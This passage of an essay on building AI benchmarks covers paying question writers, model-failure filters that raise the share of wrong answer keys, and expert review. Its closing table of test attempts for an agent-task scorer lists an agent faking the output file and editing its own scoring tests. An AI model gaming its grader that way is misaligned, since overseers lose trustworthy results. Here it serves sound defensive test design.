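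Authorship is hard to price. A doctoral student may value one more paper on a CV far above $38, while a lawyer or a nurse may have no use for it. The order of names also matters, but BIG-bench listed its authors alphabetically by first name, so contributing extra tasks did not move anyone up. Citations of BIG-bench also differ in how many authors they name. *MMTEB* lists ten, from Aarohi Srivastava to Adrià Garriga-Alonso, followed by "et al.", while *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), a paper on how to evaluate language models, continues the list to Ziyi Wu.

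Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam received a more prestigious credit than they could have counted on in 2024. The paper was published in *Nature* in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, with individual names listed at the end. A person with one accepted question can now claim some of the credit for a *Nature* paper, though a hiring committee that looks it up may not give that much weight.

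### Who answers for a mistake

Phan and colleagues collected each question writer's name and institution "to maintain accountability and accuracy". The paper's sample questions show a shortened name and a university, such as "Marc R, Queen Mary University of London". Recording names can make writers more careful and gives the organisers someone to ask when a reader disputes an answer.

Responsibility for the exam as a whole is harder to assign. Researchers normally stand behind the results of a paper they sign, but nobody can vouch for all 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. A mathematician who wrote a question on graph theory cannot judge the one on Hebrew syllables. In practice, each contributor can take responsibility for their own questions, and the organisers must do so for the rest.

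The preprint lists organisers, question contributors, late contributors and about 60 auditors separately. The *Nature* version has only three groups in its byline and places all but one of the auditors under Scale AI without identifying them as auditors, so readers can't tell who checked the questions and who organised the project.

Authorship also gives contributors little reason to return and check their questions. They receive credit when a question is accepted, and finding their own mistake a year later brings them extra work and perhaps some embarrassment. MTEB addresses this partly through its software. Each task points to a specific version of its data set, and maintainers move the task to a new version when someone finds mislabelled or duplicated examples. Published results record the version used, so Chung and colleagues can correct an error without making old and new scores look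 comparable.

Some contributors have a stake in the benchmark beyond authorship. *MMTEB* lists affiliations that include Jina AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which both produce embedding models that MTEB ranks. People who build such models know a lot about testing them, but they also benefit if the benchmark includes the kinds of tasks their models do well on. Public review helps because developers of rival models can object.

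### Fees, bounties and early access

Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write problems for FrontierMath that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The reported fee was $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, plus $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. These figures come second-hand from a job advertisement, so they reflect what Epoch planned to offer, which may differ from what it paid. Even the lowest reported fee is about eight times the average payout per reviewed question in Humanity's Last Exam.

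A fee removes most of the risk for the writer, who can compare it with the pay for other work. It also gives the organiser more control, because they can ask a writer under contract to revise a problem or keep it secret. But if every accepted problem earns the same fee, the writer gains by producing the easiest one that will pass. Epoch's range of fees gave writers a reason to do better, but someone then had to judge quality, and the writers had to trust that judgement. People may also accept less from a non-profit than from an AI company, so they need to know who is paying before they agree.

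Bounties are open offers to pay for work that meets a specification. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, has offered to pay for task ideas, detailed specifications, and finished, tested tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened a bounty in November 2024 for new tests of dangerous abilities and for software that helps a model act as an agent.

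Paying in stages suits agent tasks, which can take days to build. A contributor who can sell the specification first learns whether the sponsor likes the idea before building the task. But a sponsor that pays for ideas will receive many that nobody can turn into a reliable test, so it has reason to reserve most of the money for finished tasks.

OpenAI released Evals, a public repository of tests and the software to run them, alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Developers were waiting for access to GPT-4 for their own programs, and OpenAI gave priority to those who contributed good tests. It wanted tests that GPT-4 would fail, but contributors without access could try their questions only on the older GPT-3.5, so they had to guess whether GPT-4 would fail too.

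Offering GPT-4 access in exchange for tests cost OpenAI almost nothing and attracted developers who were keen to build products with the model. It also gave anyone who only wanted access a reason to submit the smallest test that might qualify. The reward soon lost its value, because OpenAI opened GPT-4 to its existing paying developers in July 2023.

### Paying for model failure or for expert agreement

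An organiser who wants hard questions can pay writers when current models fail to answer them, or base payment on how other people answer without seeing the key. GPQA, a set of science questions that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark to use the second approach. Its writers earned bonuses when independent experts agreed with their answers and when capable non-experts got the question wrong.

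Suppose the fee is $100 under either rule. The table shows what a writer would earn for five kinds of question.

| Question submitted | Pay if models fail | Pay if experts match the key and non-experts do not |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a correct key | $100 | $100 |
| Easy, with a correct key | $0 | $0 |
| Easy, with a mistaken key | $100 | $0 |
| Hard, with a mistaken key | $100, unless the models make the same mistake | $0, unless the experts make the same mistake |
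| So obscure that only its author can find the correct answer | $100 | $0 |

Paying writers when models fail rewards errors in the answer key, because the software marks the models' correct answers wrong. This can happen even if the writer is honest. If she makes an arithmetic slip and corrects it when rechecking her work, the models will match her key and she will lose the fee. Under the expert-agreement rule, rechecking takes time but cannot lose her a fee, because the faulty version would have earned nothing.

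Questions submitted to Humanity's Last Exam had to stump AI models and pass human review, and those that won prizes also had to satisfy judges. A wrong answer key could make a model appear to fail, so protection against such errors depended on how closely the reviewers and judges checked the answers.

GPQA's results show how demanding the expert-agreement rule is. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, reports that experts who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, against 25% for guessing among four options, even though they could search the web and spent over 30 minutes on average.

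Of GPQA's 448 questions, 198 form a subset called Diamond, for which both experts were right and most non-experts were wrong. If GPQA had paid only for questions that met this standard, writers would have earned nothing for over half of the 448. Some of those were probably sound questions that an expert happened to get wrong. A writer who knows this will avoid questions so specialized that few colleagues could confirm the answer, even though they may be the most useful for testing strong models. The payment rule can make answer keys more accurate, but it can't keep a test hard for long. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and the best models are now near the ceiling.

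The rule also works for non-scientists. *QuALITY* (2021), a reading test based on long texts, paid writers $12.50 per passage plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions. Most checkers had to agree with the writer's answer, most had to find the question answerable and unambiguous, and most people given only a short time with the text had to get it wrong. Writers earned an average of 4.2 bonuses per passage, for a total of $17.54. Nearly 30% of their pay depended on other people's answers, but the base payment limited how much they could lose to an unlucky set of checkers.

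Both versions need checkers who try hard. If non-experts give up after a minute, an easy question looks hard and its writer collects a bonus. GPQA offered non-experts large bonuses for correct answers to prevent this. A checker who is paid only for matching the answer key loses money whenever she is right and the key is wrong. Organisers who want to hear about errors should therefore also pay for well-explained disagreements.

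### Paying for checks

Each GPQA question took about half an hour to write and an hour and a half to check. Two experts spent about 15 minutes each on the checking, and three non-experts spent about 20 minutes each. The project cost about $120,000, not counting the lead researcher's salary. That is roughly $270 for each of the 448 questions, or about $600 per question if only the Diamond subset is counted.

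Prizes for writers in Humanity's Last Exam came to $200 per published question, but that figure excludes the cost of review. People with graduate degrees reviewed about 13,000 questions one to three times each in the first round, for a total of 13,000 to 39,000 reviews. GPQA's experts earned close to $100 an hour, and at that rate a 15-minute review would cost about $25. The first round would then have cost between $325,000 and $975,000, which could have exceeded the whole prize pool.

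An open call with prizes makes writing questions look inexpensive because most writers receive no money. Prizes are harder to use for reviewing, since every submission needs to be checked, including the bad ones, and a reviewer who rejects a faulty question has no winning entry. If organisers spend their whole budget on prizes, they will attract more submissions and have less money to check them. Organisers can reward reviewers without cash by giving them points towards authorship, as Enevoldsen and colleagues did.

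### Who can afford to take part

Prizes that pay $38 on average favour people who already have a salary and some control over their time. A professor can write a question during the workday and count the paper as part of her job, while a self-employed engineer has to give up paid work. CAIS and Scale AI strongly recommended that writers have at least five years in a technical industry job or be doctoral students or above, because undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy for the models. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, although many listed themselves as independent researchers.

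The finished exam is 41% mathematics and 4% engineering. The organisers deliberately emphasised mathematics, and engineering problems often have no single right answer, so the rewards were probably not the main cause of this imbalance. They may still have contributed, since a mathematician can often write a hard question with a short answer using only a notebook, while an engineer may need to explain a whole system and get permission to use an employer's data.

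Contest rules also exclude some people. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) barred the company's employees, its current contractors and people under sanctions from winning prizes, and required entrants to be over 18. Winners had to pay their own tax and make sure they could legally accept the money. Questions had to be in clear English, which is an extra burden for many experts, even when writing about their own language or region.

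Running models can be another expense. Speakers of languages with little digital text often also have little computing power, so Enevoldsen and colleagues asked for results from just two small models with each new task and encouraged contributors to shrink large data sets before submitting them. These lower computing demands may matter more to a volunteer with an ordinary computer than a slim chance of winning $500.

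## Accepting only questions that current models fail

A question for Humanity's Last Exam reached a human reviewer only after several AI models had failed to answer it. This filter spared reviewers many easy questions and helped make the exam very hard for the models of its time. But such filters tend to admit questions with wrong answer keys, and they lower the scores of the models used for filtering.

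### How the exam's filter worked

When a writer entered a draft question, the exam's website ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also ran questions without an image on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o then compared each response with the writer's answer key. Phan and colleagues warned reviewers that GPT-4o sometimes marked a correct response as wrong, and asked them to confirm that the models had really failed.

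A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. The rule for multiple-choice questions was looser, because a model can pick the right option by luck. The main text of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing, while the methods section allows at most one model to be right. The two versions agree for a text question with five options, since one correct model in six is 17% and guessing gives 20%. Only four models attempted image questions, so one correct model is 25%, and a five-option image question with that result would fail the main text's rule but pass the one in the methods section.

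A rule that allows one model to answer correctly keeps many more hard questions than a strict rule that requires every model to fail. Suppose six models guess at random among five options on a question that none of them understands. All six will be wrong 26% of the time (0.8⁶), so the strict rule would reject about three-quarters of such questions. No more than one will be right 66% of the time, so the looser rule would reject only about a third.

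About 19% of the logged attempts passed (13,000 of more than 70,000). The share of distinct questions that passed could be much higher, because a writer could change a number or add an answer option and try again. The exam's guidelines encouraged some of these revisions. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the writer was supposed to change the question to make a lucky guess less likely.

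Letting writers retry also makes the filter less reliable, because a model's answers vary between runs. If a model solves a question half the time and the writer tries three trivially different wordings, the model has an 87.5% chance of failing at least one, so the accepted wording may be no harder than the others.

The organisers later flagged questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it, inspected them by hand, and removed any whose answer was easy to find online. Leading models scored about the same on the exam before and after these removals.

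### Why wrong answer keys pass so easily

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. The filter will therefore usually accept a faulty question unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the writer, while it accepts a sound question only if it is too hard for the models.

Let e be the share of submissions with a wrong key, and let f be the share of sound submissions that pass the filter. Assume that every submission with a wrong key passes. Then a share e of all submissions is faulty and passes, and a share (1 − e)f is sound and passes. Among the accepted questions, the share with a wrong key is

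e / (e + (1 − e)f)

If 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key (e = 5%) and current models fail 10% of the sound ones (f = 10%), the filter accepts all 50 faulty questions and 95 of the 950 sound ones. About 34% of the 145 accepted questions then have a wrong key. The filter adds no new errors, but it raises the share of faulty questions by removing 90% of the sound ones and none of the faulty ones.

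The table gives the share of wrong keys after filtering for other values.

| Wrong keys among submissions | If half of sound questions pass | If one in ten passes | If one in fifty passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 85% |

As models improve, accepting only the questions they fail produces a larger share of questions with wrong answer keys. Stronger models fail fewer sound questions, but they are still marked wrong just as often when the key is wrong. Question writers would have to become more careful just to keep the share of errors constant.

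Some faulty questions will not pass, although the formula assumes they all do. A model may make the same mistake as the writer, or the wording may allow two answers and the model may give the one in the key. If only 60% of faulty questions pass, the share of errors in the worked example falls from 34% to 24%. The formula also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in easy and hard questions. Writers probably make more mistakes on hard ones, which would raise the share.

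Testing questions against models can also help writers catch their own mistakes. If several models agree on an answer that differs from the writer's, a careful writer will recheck her work and may find an error. But a writer who earns a prize or authorship when models fail has less reason to recheck.

None of this gives an error rate for Humanity's Last Exam. The 19% figure can't be used as f, because it counts attempts and mixes sound questions with faulty ones, and e can't be determined from the log. The formula also covers only the filter, whereas human reviewers then examined the 13,000 questions and later audits measured errors directly.

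### Low scores by construction

The models in the filter scored a little above zero on the exact-answer questions they had screened. Each would have scored zero if it always gave the same answer to the same question. The table combines results from the preprint by Phan and colleagues and from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version published in *Nature*.

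| Model | Named as part of the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text questions only) |
| o3-mini, high setting | No | 13.4% (text questions only) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No, released after the exam | 7.8% |
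| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, released after the exam | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No, released after the exam | 25.3% |

The *Nature* version acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design". It attributes scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy was higher than on exact-answer questions.

Because models' answers vary randomly, a question can pass the filter even if a model sometimes solves it. Suppose GPT-4o is the only model in the filter, and it has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 submitted questions. It would fail about 800 of them, and those would pass. When the organisers run the finished exam, GPT-4o would still have a 20% chance of solving each question, because failing it once has not changed the model. It would solve about 160 of the 800 and score 20%, the same as without the filter. The filter works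 much better on questions that a model always solves, since it removes all of them.

Updates to the models may have added a few more correct answers. The organisers tested versions of GPT-4o and o1 dated 20 November and 17 December 2024, but the call for questions had opened in September, so neither version can have been used to screen the earliest submissions.

The organisers chose to keep the questions that a model solved on the retest. Filtering a second time would have pushed scores closer to zero without making the remaining questions harder, and by the formula above it would also have raised the share of wrong answer keys. The organisers warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

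It is hard to say how much the filter lowered the scores of the models used in it. xAI's Grok 2, which was not used in the filter, scored only 3.0%, so the questions were also hard for a model they had not been selected to defeat. On text questions, o3-mini, which was not used in the filter either, scored 13.4%, while o1, which was, scored 7.8%. The filter may explain some of that gap. But o3-mini's lead was mainly in mathematics, where it scored 18.6% to o1's 7.4%, and it trailed o1 in the humanities, with 5.2% to 8.8%. If the filter had simply handicapped o1, o1 should have trailed in both subjects, although the humanities comparison involves only about 200 questions.

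The filter also exaggerates progress over time. GPT-5 scored 22.6 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, partly because the filter selected questions that GPT-4o had failed. The *Nature* version lists the later models separately because their developers could see the public questions. Models that were not used in the filter can still score low, as Claude 4 Sonnet did with 7.8%.

The filter also distorts the exam's measurements of overconfidence. The organisers asked each model how confident it was in its answers and compared this with how often it was right. A model that is 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right judges its own accuracy perfectly. If a filter keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, the model will still be 90% confident but almost never right, so it will look very overconfident. GPT-4o had a calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy,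 of 89%. Grok 2's was 87%, which suggests that much of the overconfidence was real, although questions that defeat six models will tend to defeat similar models too.

### Earlier tests written to defeat a model

Researchers had seen these effects several years earlier with simpler tasks. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues used natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to write statements that a model would misjudge.

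One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, which contradicts the passage, but the model judged the statement correct. Two other people checked the worker's label and disagreed with each other. A third person agreed with the worker, so the item stayed in. The test sets contained only items that the model got wrong and that other people had confirmed in this way.

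Workers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. After each try they saw the probability the model gave each label, and they earned a bonus for every confirmed success. The first round used BERT, an early language model from Google. The next two used RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook, also trained on the items collected in earlier rounds. Workers needed an average of 3.4 tries in the first round and 6.4 in each of the next two, partly because the limit was higher.

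Across the three rounds, 18.5% of the workers' items fooled the model, but other people confirmed only about half of these (9.5% of all items). If all the unconfirmed items were faulty and every faulty item fooled the model, then e was about 9% and f about 10%, not far from the worked example above. The confirmed share also fell as the models improved, in line with the formula. On Wikipedia passages, it was 62% in the first round, 49% in the second and 47% in the third.

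This evidence is incomplete because Nie and colleagues did not have people check the items that the model got right, some of which may have had bad labels. Some unconfirmed labels may also have been correct but too subtle for the checkers to recognize as correct.

A model can score far lower than a similar model on a test it was used to build. BERT scored 0% on the first test set by design, because the set contained only items that BERT had answered wrongly. RoBERTa, trained on the same two older data sets, scored 47.6%, where guessing would give 33%. The two models had scored almost the same on one of those older data sets, with 91.3% for BERT and 92.6% for RoBERTa.

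In the later rounds, when RoBERTa was the target, the order reversed. BERT scored 28.9% to RoBERTa's 25.4% on the second test set, and 28.8% to 22.1% on the third. The weaker model came out ahead each time, but both models scored below chance, so neither set was much use for ranking them.

Nie and colleagues had tried to reduce this effect. In the second and third rounds they trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and chose one at random for each try, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The copies still scored only about 20% on their own rounds, and Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found weaknesses shared by models of that type.

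Facebook built its Dynabench platform on the same method. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes four initial language tasks in which each example should fool a model but not another person. The second condition helps keep out unanswerable questions and wrong answer keys. The filter in Humanity's Last Exam had no such condition, and the organisers left those problems to later review. *Dynatask* (2022) extended the platform to any task and let organisers revise a benchmark once models had mastered it.

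A test written to defeat one model may also end up concentrated on the kinds of question that model gets wrong. To look for such patterns, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, hand-labelled all 3,200 items in the three development sets by the kind of reasoning each required and compared models on each kind. This is laborious, but it can show whether a low score comes from a broad weakness or from one type of trick. Phan and colleagues recognise the same risk in their own exam, noting that a question can stump models without testing advanced knowledge.

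### Whether filtered tests rank models fairly

In Adversarial NLI, the target model and the difficulty of the items changed together from round to round. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, separated the two by filtering existing tests. They filtered each of four data sets, two on language inference and two on common-sense reasoning, 18 times, using a different model as the adversary each time. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered version.

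AFLite works with the adversary's internal representation of each item. It trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data and removes the test items that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until few easy items remain. In most cases, the first pass removed over half of the test.

Filtering made the tests harder for all the models. On one of the language inference sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, especially on the two language inference sets. On the common-sense sets, stronger models still tended to score higher, though not in a consistent order.

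Some of this instability is expected on a very hard test. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. But luck does not explain why, when tested on questions filtered with a version of themselves, almost all the models fell in the rankings, often by several places, and none rose.

Phang and colleagues also looked at how well people agreed on the answers. Each item in the two language inference sets had labels from five people, at least three of whom had to agree. The items left after filtering with stronger adversaries had lower agreement, while the easy items removed in the first pass had very high agreement. The remaining items could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers could not tell which. Whatever the reason, comparisons between models depended on the items that people disputed most.

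These results are old, and the largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers also trained each model separately for each task, which is not how people use modern chatbots. Phang and colleagues had only two data sets that people had written against a model, Adversarial NLI and one other. They found signs that the target model was disadvantaged most, but not enough to draw a firm conclusion. The 2025 results from Humanity's Last Exam are more recent but less informative, because they include no scores on an unfiltered version of the exam. The penalty for a model used to build a test is well supported for the small models of 2021, but its size for current models is uncertain.

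### Why organisers still filter, and how they can limit the damage

The best argument for a difficulty filter is that it saves work. Without one, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam might have had to read up to 57,000 more drafts. At only five minutes each, that would take 4,750 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. The actual saving was smaller because many attempts were versions of the same question. Writers also benefit because they learn within one session what current models can do, instead of waiting weeks for a rejection.

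Filtering out questions that current models can answer also delays saturation. An exam on which most models start below 10% can record several generations of progress, but it gives little information about the lowest-scoring models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.1% and 4.6%, each with a margin of error of 0.8 points, so their scores could not show which was better.

One remedy for unfair rankings is to filter with models from several developers, so that the penalty doesn't fall on only one company's models. Humanity's Last Exam did this to some extent. It used six models from three companies, but four of them came from OpenAI. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of adversaries, but they note that this costs more and would not solve the problem of disputed items.

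Requiring several models to fail each question could increase the share of accepted questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose that 5% of submissions have a wrong key, that all of these pass the filter, and that each model fails half of the sound questions. With one model in the filter, half of the sound questions pass, and 10% of the accepted questions have a wrong key. With six models that fail independently, only 1.6% of the sound questions pass, and the share with a wrong key rises to 77%. Real models tend to fail the same questions, so the true increase would be smaller. An organiser could avoid most of it by using models from different developers and choosing one at random for each attempt, as Nie and colleagues did with their copies of RoBERTa.

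Organisers can also keep some easy questions by setting aside a random sample of unfiltered questions and publishing a separate score for it. They could then measure how much the filter had changed the ranking of the models. The sample would also help to distinguish between weak models, and an unexpectedly low score on easy questions could indicate a fault in the harness. Collecting these questions would take little extra work, because writers produce many of them while trying to write hard ones. They would still need correct answer keys, and the sample would saturate quickly.

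In the worked example, checking the answer keys before running the filter takes about seven times as much work as checking them afterward, and leaves the same share of wrong keys. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong keys and never rejects a sound question. If she checks all 1,000 submissions first, 10 faulty and 95 sound questions remain after filtering. If she checks only the 145 questions that pass the filter, she ends up with the same numbers. Just under 10% of the remaining keys are wrong in both cases.

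Checking questions before running models on them helps because the writer has to settle the answer before learning which version makes the models fail. Organisers can get some of this benefit cheaply by requiring a final answer and a full solution before any model runs, and a new solution whenever the question changes. They can then save the expensive checks for the most suspicious cases. If models from different companies all give the same answer and it differs from the key, a second expert should solve the question without seeing either answer.

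Some disagreements will remain after careful checking because the question has no single right answer. For these, Phang and colleagues propose collecting more human answers and testing whether a model can predict their distribution. This suits language tasks that many people can judge, but it would be hard for questions in Humanity's Last Exam that only a few specialists understand. They also advise against measuring a filtered test's difficulty with the models used to filter it. Grok 2's score of 3.0% is therefore better evidence of the exam's difficulty than the 2.7% scored by GPT-4o, which was used in the filter.

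## Checks on submissions before release

A difficulty filter lets through faulty questions as well as hard ones, so organisers have to check whatever passes it. Some ask experts to read each item, and others run the scoring system on answers they already know to be right or wrong. Both methods miss errors, and adding more reviewers helps less than one would expect from simple arithmetic.

### Two rounds of review for Humanity's Last Exam

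The roughly 13,000 questions that were too hard for the models went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who chose questions in their own fields. Phan and colleagues compare the first round to journal peer review, because reviewers sent each question's writer comments to help improve it. The organisers asked reviewers to look at ten or more worked examples before starting, and estimated that a review would take three to five minutes.

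Reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5. They gave 0 to questions that anyone could answer with a web search, that asked for a proof or explanation, or that concerned ethics. A hard question that did not need graduate-level knowledge could get a 3. Film trivia, riddles and chess strategy were acceptable if difficult enough. Questions about law needed a date, such as "as of 2024", so that new legislation could not change the answer. Reviewers could also choose "unsure" if they doubted the answer or found the submitter suspicious.

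For the second round, the organisers picked reviewers who had given thorough feedback in the first. These reviewers read each question together with the earlier comments and scored it from 0 to 6. Questions got a low score of 3 if they were easy to look up, or hard only because the models had no calculator and could not run code. The organisers then made the final decision. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the 2,500 public questions and the private set came from the roughly 6,000 candidates left after the first round.

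Reviewers did not have to check a writer's full solution if this would take more than five minutes. They were only supposed to check whether the answer made sense as a response to the question, and could skip even that if they lacked the background. The *Nature* version leaves out the time limit and says that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. The scoring guidelines are mostly about difficulty, originality and wording. A question could therefore score well in both rounds even if only its writer had worked out the answer.

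The five-minute rule kept the work manageable. One to three first-round reviews of each of the 13,000 questions, at three to five minutes per review, take between 650 and 3,250 hours in total. If a full solution takes an hour, solving every question once would take 13,000 hours. But solving only the 2,500 questions chosen for publication would take 2,500 hours, which is within the range for the first round, though finding enough specialists would have been harder than finding the time.

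The organisers had people solve two samples of at least 200 questions each before release. They used the first sample to learn which kinds of question tended to be imprecise, such as those that were open-ended, relied on rounded numbers, or came from writers with low acceptance rates. They removed or revised similar questions across the exam and then drew the second sample. This method uses a small audit to improve the whole exam, but it cannot find an isolated error in a question that looks precise. Even after these repairs, the organisers estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

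### FrontierMath's second look

FrontierMath has only several hundred problems, so Epoch AI could give each one more attention. Expert mathematicians checked every problem for correctness and ambiguity, assessed its difficulty rating, and looked for shortcuts that would let a model reach the answer by matching patterns without understanding the problem. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random subsample and found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. It compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and said it was expanding its reviews and its rewards for reporting errors.

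An error rate estimated from a subsample is very uncertain unless the subsample is large. If reviewers recheck 40 problems and find two errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. The estimate also includes only the errors that the second reviewer notices. According to a May 2026 update to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review has flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believes most of the flags are valid. If the original problems were faulty at that rate, the second reviewers noticed only about one error in seven. This comparison is rough because Epoch added harder problems after the first release.

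### What a second reviewer adds

In the worked example of the difficulty filter, 50 of the 145 accepted questions, or 34%, had a wrong answer key. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the wrong keys and never rejects a sound question. This leaves 25 faulty questions and 95 sound ones, so about 21% of the remaining keys are wrong. If a second reviewer independently catches half of the remaining errors, the share falls to about 12%.

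More generally, let w be the share of questions with a wrong key before review, and suppose that each of k independent reviewers catches a share c of the errors that reach them. The share of wrong keys among the remaining questions is then

w(1 − c)ᵏ / (w(1 − c)ᵏ + 1 − w)

The table starts from the same 34%.

| Errors each reviewer catches | After one reviewer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
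| 20% | 30% | 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

One reviewer who catches 80% of errors leaves slightly fewer errors behind than two who each catch half. An organiser with a fixed budget may therefore do better to pay one reviewer to solve each question carefully than to pay several to read it quickly. Nobody has published the catch rate for a five-minute review of a Humanity's Last Exam question, so the exam can't be placed in this table.

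The formula assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is rarely true because some errors are harder to see than others. Any reader will notice a missing unit, but may miss a false step deep in a proof unless they redo the calculation. Suppose that half of the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer working alone would catch 50% of all errors, but the first removes most of the obvious ones and leaves the second with mainly subtle ones to find. After two reviewers, 18% of the remaining questions are wrong, instead of the 12% that the formula gives, and a third reviewer reduces this only to 16%.

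Reviewers also influence one another and rely on the same information. In the second round of Humanity's Last Exam, they saw the first round's comments, so a confident early review could make a later reader less suspicious. All reviewers could also see the question writer's solution, and accepting a plausible argument is easier than working out a different one. Specialists in one field may have learned the same outdated result from the same textbook. Phan and colleagues report that whether an answer was valid sometimes depended on a decades-old paper that only one reviewer knew. Another reviewer with the same training would not have helped much in those cases.

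Organisers can make reviews more independent by asking the second reviewer to answer the question before seeing the answer key, as GPQA did with its experts. They can also choose reviewers from different institutions or neighbouring specialities. Both measures take more work than another quick reading, and when the reviewer's answer differs from the key, someone has to compare the two solutions to determine which is right.

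### Written rules and trial runs

The Last Translation Benchmark requires contributors to show that a good answer exists. In one item, models must translate the Italian sentence "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" into English. Most write "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer to the question. The contributor's translation keeps the word *formaggio*, and a written rule requires any correct translation to do the same.

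Zouhar and colleagues built a website where contributors enter a text and their own translation of it. Contributors then see the output of up to ten translation systems and write rules for the mistakes they notice. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro checks every translation against every rule. Contributors can submit the item only if their own translation passes and no more than two of the machine translations do. They needed ten attempts on average to produce a valid item, and each accepted item cost about $0.12 in computing.

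Requiring the contributor's own translation to pass removes some of the faulty items that an ordinary difficulty filter lets through. If no translation can satisfy a rule, the contributor's will fail. But the same person writes the translation and the rule, so someone who misunderstands an idiom will make the same mistake in both. The software will then accept the item, and a human reviewer will have to find the mistake.

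Each item is reviewed by one other contributor who knows both languages. The reviewer asks whether an expert translator given the same text could produce a passing translation, and whether the models' errors are large enough to matter to a reader. If either answer is no, the item goes back to its writer with comments. The 260 contributors come from 177 institutions, so it is easy to find a second reader for German or Hindi, but it must be much harder for the 31 languages with a single item each. Zouhar and colleagues describe reviewers as "fluent" in one place and "reasonably proficient" in another. The second description is probably more accurate for pairs such as Sandawe, a Tanzanian language, and Arabic.

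The project also ran a small test that shows how much a rule can affect a reader's judgement. Twenty-two bilingual annotators rated translations of 317 items, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, they gave the contributors' translations an average of 81 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77. With the rules, the averages were 91 and 68. The rules may have helped annotators notice real errors they had missed, or led them to treat small errors as serious. A reviewer who sees the rule from the start could be influenced in the same way, so a first reading without it would help check whether the error is noticeable.

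CALAMITA, a collection of more than 20 Italian-language tasks, relies more on trial runs. The organisers piloted the tasks on language models and analysed the errors. Contributing teams design whole tasks, with their own data, instructions and scoring methods. The Italian Association for Computational Linguistics coordinates the project, and over 80 people from universities, companies and public bodies have contributed.

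Organisers run a pilot of this kind to find the reason for each failure, not to filter items by difficulty. For example, a model may appear to be poor at Italian because the scoring program accepts only the letter B and rejects "la seconda" ("the second one"). Reviewing failures will not reveal every problem, because if a model and the answer key share a mistake, the model's answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to check the item.

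### Testing the scorer for computer tasks

To test the program that scores an agent's work, builders can run it before release on attempts whose correct scores they already know. In a hypothetical task, an agent must repair a program that adds up invoices in several currencies, then save the correct total in a file.

| Attempt | Correct score | Likely fault if the score is different |
|---|---|---|
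| The contributor's reference solution | Pass | The task is impossible as set up, or the scorer rejects correct work |
| A correct repair written in another way | Pass | The scorer demands details that the instructions never mention |
| An empty attempt | Fail | The scorer gives credit for the starting state |
| A file containing the right total, with no repair | Fail | The scorer looks only at the final number |
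| An edited copy of the scoring tests | Fail | The agent can change the program that grades it |

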